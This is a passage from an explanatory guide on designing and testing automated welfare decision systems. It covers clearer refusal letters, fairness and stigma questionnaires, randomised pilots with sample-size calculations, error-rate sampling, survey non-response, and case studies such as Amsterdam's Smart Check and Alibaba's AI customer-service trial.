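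Ruth can help prevent this by recording the cause of each reversal, such as a wrong entry, a missing fact, a badly written rule or a staff mistake. When the same cause appears five times in a month, the manager responsible for the software should have to change the rule or explain in writing why not. Twelve reversals over hospital stays would be more than enough. If the agency starts asking about hospital stays before it stops a payment, the next person in Denise's position won't need a review.

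## Testing whether the design works

Suppose Denise's agency adopts the better letter, asks about hospital stays and gives Ruth more time for each file. Six months later, complaints have fallen by a third. Fewer people may have reason to complain, but complaints, like appeals, can also fall because a reassuring letter discourages people from making them or because people give up.

Satisfaction scores have a similar weakness. People who keep their benefit will probably give the agency a good score whatever its letters are like. Someone can also be satisfied with a wrong decision because she doesn't know it is wrong. The caller who was missing £400 a month for her nephew might have given Universal Credit the highest score the day before she rang.

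The agency has to find out separately whether people feel fairly treated, whether they understand the decision, and whether wrong decisions get corrected. A change that improves one can make another worse.

### When people feel better informed but miss more mistakes

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), published by the UK's financial regulator, tested explanations of automated credit decisions on 8,860 adults. Participants imagined being the applicant in five invented credit applications. They were told that the lender's algorithm could make mistakes, and they earned money for correctly choosing whether to accept or challenge each decision. Some saw a list of the data available to the algorithm. Others got a fuller explanation, which included the facts that mattered most and the exact rule.

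| | List of data | Fuller explanation with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had enough information | 62% | 78% |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | 76% |
| Could name the most important fact | 67% | 85% |
| Challenged a refusal based on wrong data | 92% | 92% |
| Challenged a refusal that relied too much on one fact | 77% | 59% |
| Challenged a refusal that ignored relevant facts | 51% | 31% |

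A lender that tested only the first three rows would have chosen the explanation that let more mistakes through. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the rule checked whether the lender had followed it but not whether it made sense.

This is a concern for the better letter to Denise, because that letter also explains the rule. It does add that the agency doesn't know why her form didn't come, which may keep her from accepting the rule too easily. She also knows about her hospital stay first-hand, which participants couldn't do for an invented applicant. The agency would have to test whether that is enough.

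### Questions to ask

Researchers who measure fair treatment often use a 20-item questionnaire by the psychologist Jason Colquitt. It has four items on respect and five on information, according to *From Organizational Justice Perceptions to Turnover Intentions*. *Motivation and Justice at Work*, a study of pay, gives examples of these items, in which employees rate how far the manager "has treated you in a polite manner" and "has explained the procedures thoroughly".

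The questions can be adapted for claimants. *Empowerment of personal injury victims through the internet*, the plan for a randomised trial, has people seeking compensation answer them about their own lawyer, and the ones on respect about the opposing side too. Software is harder to rate. Binns and colleagues dropped some items after early testing, including one about being able to express views and feelings, partly because they made little sense for a computer. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) instead asks whether the decisions themselves treat people with respect and consider their dignity. Denise's agency should ask about its letters and its staff separately, because a combined rating could fail to show that a letter was curt if Sam's call was kind.

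Asking questions that have right answers is a better way to measure understanding than asking people whether an explanation is clear. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021) asks people whether explanations are "clear in meaning" and "easy to comprehend", but someone who has misread a letter can sincerely agree with both. After reading her letter, for example, Denise should be able to say which payment she won't get (£420 on 11 April), how to restart her benefit, and the last ordinary day to ask for a review (1 May).

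*Feeling heard* (Roos, Postmes and Koudenburg, 2023) uses surveys in the Netherlands and the United States to develop an eight-item scale that the agency could use for phone calls. People rate statements about a conversation, such as "I could say what I really wanted to say", "the other listened to what I said" and "we understood each other". The researchers warn that feeling heard by a government may differ from feeling heard by a person.

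The scale also doesn't measure whether anything happened afterwards. When Dutch participants explained in their own words why they had felt heard, almost half mentioned effort, such as the other person taking action or helping without being asked. None of the eight items covers this, so a sympathetic call handler with no power to reopen a case could score well. The agency should add its own question: "Did we do anything about what you told us?"

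### Measuring shame

People who are ashamed of claiming may never complain or appeal, so the agency should measure stigma too. Lasky-Fink and colleagues developed a stigma scale in their January 2026 study, which surveyed 11,164 Americans in four parts. The scale separates four kinds of stigma, and each of its statements names a particular benefit, which in this study was Medicaid.

| Kind of stigma | Sample statement |
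|---|---|
| Societal: negative beliefs about claimants | "Most people who receive Medicaid waste money when they have it" |
| Internalised: a claimant's own shame | "I would be ashamed if I received Medicaid" |
| General anticipated: expecting other people's contempt | "Other people would think I was inferior if they knew I received Medicaid" |
| Anticipated treatment: expecting to be treated badly as a claimant | "I would be treated poorly when applying for Medicaid" |

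Internalised stigma had the strongest link with whether people would claim. Among people on low incomes, willingness to apply was 19 percentage points lower when stigma was one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an average person and someone in the top sixth. This is a correlation, so reducing shame might not raise applications by as much.

A separate experiment in the study produced the finding that wider eligibility reduces stigma but simpler access raises it. The 4,000 participants compared pairs of invented programmes and chose the one from each pair that they would be more ashamed to use. They were 1.9 percentage points less likely to choose a programme if it gave goods or services instead of unrestricted cash, which is simpler to use.

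The effect of paperwork depended on participants' politics. Conservatives were 3.7 points less likely to say they would be ashamed of a programme with heavy requirements than of one with light requirements, while liberals were 3.2 points more likely. The study's summary, that simplifying access increases stigma, is therefore too broad, at least for paperwork. Most participants were not deciding whether to claim anything.

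If Denise's agency replaced its review form with automatic renewal, some claimants might feel they had done less to earn the money. That would be a reason to change how the agency describes the benefit.

### Before launch

The first test needs about twenty people the agency has refused, including some who find reading difficult. Each reads a letter about an invented case, answers the factual questions and shows what they would do next. Some letters should contain a mistake, such as wages from a job the person in the case has left, so the team can count how many readers object to it.

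Watching people read notices also shows which words frighten them. In U.S. Digital Response's *Journeys and Experiences on the Path to Renewing Medicaid Health Coverage* (2024), the parent of a child who might need emergency surgery at any moment said, "we freak out when it says denied". If a renewal is waiting only on a missing document, the notice should say so before it uses a word like "denied".

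The agency should delay the launch if more than a few readers can't say what they will lose or how to object, or if most miss the planted mistakes. A good result proves less than a bad one, because even if 16 out of 20 readers succeed, the share of all claimants who would succeed could easily be anywhere from 60 to 90 percent.

The team should also run the software on old cases and have staff check the results, without affecting the people concerned. Amsterdam did this with Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city wrote down its aims beforehand: fewer investigations, a higher share that found a real problem, no bias against vulnerable groups, and better results than caseworkers.

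The check found that the model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city adjusted the training data, and most of this gap disappeared. But when the city used the model on real applications in the summer of 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than other applicants, and women 22 percent more often than men. The number of investigations increased, but they were hardly more likely to find anything.

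Amsterdam shelved the system that November. *Researchworthiness*, the official Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, gives the system's status as "out of use" but still lists more equal treatment and better judgement than staff among its advantages. The city could stop partly because it had set aims that the model could fail to meet. However, the pilot had a serious flaw in that the model replaced the old process for everyone, leaving no similar applicants to compare the results with.

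### A randomised pilot

The agency can get that comparison by choosing at random who goes through the new process while everyone else stays on the old one. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) recommends first publishing a plan for what the researchers will measure and how they will analyse it. Without a published plan, managers can look through twenty results and report only the best one.

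The team also has to decide whether to randomise claimants or staff. It can test letters by sending different versions to different claimants. But if Ruth learns to ring people before deciding, she will probably start doing it for everyone, so a test of new review methods should randomise whole review teams.

Suppose reviews currently correct 10 percent of wrong refusals, and the agency hopes that a new letter will raise this to 13 percent. It wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise if it is real, and only a 5 percent chance of finding a difference when there is none. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, each group needs about

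(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

people. With 0.10 and 0.13, this comes to about 1,770 wrongly refused people in each group. If 8 percent of refusals are wrong, the agency has to refuse about 22,000 people in each group to get that many.

The agency also doesn't know which refusals were wrong. With random assignment, though, both groups should contain about the same share of wrong refusals, so the agency can compare corrected mistakes as a share of all refusals. That share would rise from 0.8 to 1.04 percent, and detecting the rise takes about 24,800 refusals in each group by the same formula. Another reviewer should confirm each correction, so that a letter doesn't appear to work just because it makes reviewers more likely to give in.

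An agency that refuses 5,000 people a year can't run a trial of this size. It could detect a doubling from 10 to 20 percent with about 2,900 refusals in each group, which would take a little over a year to collect. For smaller improvements, it would have to join with other agencies or rely on weaker evidence.

If the new process also prevents mistakes, the agency should count the wrong refusals still standing after three months for every 1,000 people who entered each process, rather than the share of errors corrected. Asking about hospital stays before stopping a payment would prevent many of the errors that are easiest to correct, so the share corrected might fall even though people were better off.

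The rollout should stop if that number is clearly higher under the new process, even if people say they feel better treated. It should also stop if the number rises among people who are disabled or don't speak the main language, even if the overall average doesn't rise. The agency should act on some failures without waiting for statistics. For example, if the software stops the payment of someone who has told the agency she is in hospital, the agency should suspend automatic payment stops that day.

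### What a pilot at Alibaba found

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, ran a randomised pilot of AI customer service in August 2024. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 680,676 chats handled by 647 workers. About half the workers supervised an AI that dealt with standard problems. They could take over a chat themselves, or monitoring software could call them in. The other workers handled all their chats without the AI.

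In the chats that the AI was allowed to handle, the average satisfaction rating fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. But the share of customers who came back about the same problem within seven days, a rough measure of whether the company had solved it, didn't clearly change.

These chats made up only 5.8 percent of the total. Workers with the AI gave more attention to their other chats, where ratings rose by 0.09 points. Across all chats, neither measure clearly changed, so a manager who looked only at the overall averages would have missed the problem.

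Wang and colleagues then compared chats that began with the AI with similar ones handled entirely by staff:

| What happened | Chats | Change in rating | Change in repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI finished alone | 3,874 | −0.86 | No clear change |
| Software called in a worker because the problem was too hard | 4,879 | No clear change | No clear change |
| A worker stepped in without being called | 1,362 | −0.52 | Down 3.2 percentage points, but possibly by chance |
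| Software called in a worker because the customer was frustrated | 954 | −0.93 | Up 6 percentage points |

Workers who took over from the AI when a customer was already frustrated wrote fewer messages and did less to find a solution. The researchers think these workers saw little chance of rescuing the conversation. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result, because the researchers matched similar chats instead of assigning them at random. They still suggest that an agency should report results separately for people whom the software refers to staff because they are distressed, and check how early it refers them.

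Customers rated only 17 percent of chats, and those who didn't come back may have given up without getting their problem solved. The AI is two years old, and a current model might well write better replies. Alibaba gave the AI to all its workers the day after the pilot ended, which left almost no time to act on the results. An agency should schedule a gap between the end of its pilot and the earliest date for a wider launch.

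### After launch

Rules, records and claimants all change, so the agency has to keep checking that the design works. The most useful regular check is for staff to re-decide a random sample of refusals, along with a few approved cases, without seeing the original decisions. This is the same blind check suggested earlier for cases that software had classed as clear.

Suppose staff re-decide 400 refusals and find 32 wrong. The error rate is 8 percent, and the margin of error is

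1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.027,

or 2.7 percentage points. The true rate is therefore probably between 5.3 and 10.7 percent. This holds whether 2 percent of people appeal or 40 percent, because the agency chose the cases at random. At 40 minutes each, the work takes about 267 hours.

If the agency refused 20,000 people that year, about 1,600 refusals were wrong. If reviews corrected 160 of them, the correction rate was 10 percent, but the margin of error runs from 7.5 to 15 percent. The sample is therefore too small to detect the three-point rise the trial was designed to find, though it is good for checking whether the software is making far too many mistakes.

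The agency should set its limit before it sees the result. If the limit were 5 percent, even the low end of the range would be too high, and staff should take over refusals until someone finds the cause. If it were 7 percent, the agency should sample another 400 cases before deciding. Either way, it should immediately pay the 32 people it has found.

Between samples, a dashboard can track survey answers, waiting times and successful reviews for each group of claimants. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops to choose such measures at Kiva, a non-profit through which people lend small sums to borrowers around the world. Nine employees took part, but no borrowers. Staff know what the system can record and will use the dashboard, but they are less likely than claimants to think of a measure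 such as "how many times did you have to tell us you were ill?" The agency should therefore let people it has refused choose some of the measures too.

### People missing from the results

The people a bad process harms most may be the least likely to answer a survey about it. They may be ill, have moved, or want nothing more to do with the agency. In 2023 more than 9 million Americans lost Medicaid cover for procedural reasons, such as missing or incomplete paperwork, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Outreach and Assistance from Navigators on Medicaid Renewals*. A survey posted to the same addresses as the paperwork would probably miss many of them.

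*Navigating Medicaid* (Myerson, Espeseth and Dague, 2025) tested ways of reaching people whose coverage was due for renewal, and found that over 20 percent of addresses or phone numbers might be wrong. Changing the written messages made no difference to renewals. Adding a recorded phone call raised them by 1 percentage point overall and by 4 points among members of Native American tribes. These small gains suggest that an agency should try another way of contacting people before it rewords its written messages again.

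A survey can be misleading when many people don't answer it. If 300 out of 1,000 people respond and 240 of them, or 80 percent, feel fairly treated, the true share among all 1,000 could be anything from 24 to 94 percent, depending on what the other 700 think. The agency can narrow this range by picking 70 of the 700 at random, trying hard to reach them by phone, through advisers and with home visits, and paying them for their time. If it reaches all 70 and 35 feel fairly treated, the estimate for the whole group falls to 59 percent.

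For payments and corrections, the agency can avoid most of this problem by using its own records. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, used government registers to track employment for about 2,000 refugee cases in Switzerland, and lost track of fewer than 3 percent of adults in three years. Placement officers received a recommended region for each case, which came either from an algorithm designed to improve the chance of employment or from a draw that imitated existing practice. Neither the officers nor the refugees knew which method had been used.

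The two groups did about equally well in the first year, but after three years an adult had a job in 47.7 percent of cases without the algorithm and 5.2 percentage points more with it. A six-month pilot would probably have shown no effect. The registers can't show whether refugees felt that anyone had considered their wishes, so an agency also needs surveys.

The timing of a survey also affects who answers. A link texted to Denise on 2 April would have arrived while she was in hospital and unaware that her benefit had ended. The agency should ask again a month later, accept answers by phone, and let her sister help. Until someone reaches her, the agency should record her response as "not known" rather than "no complaint".
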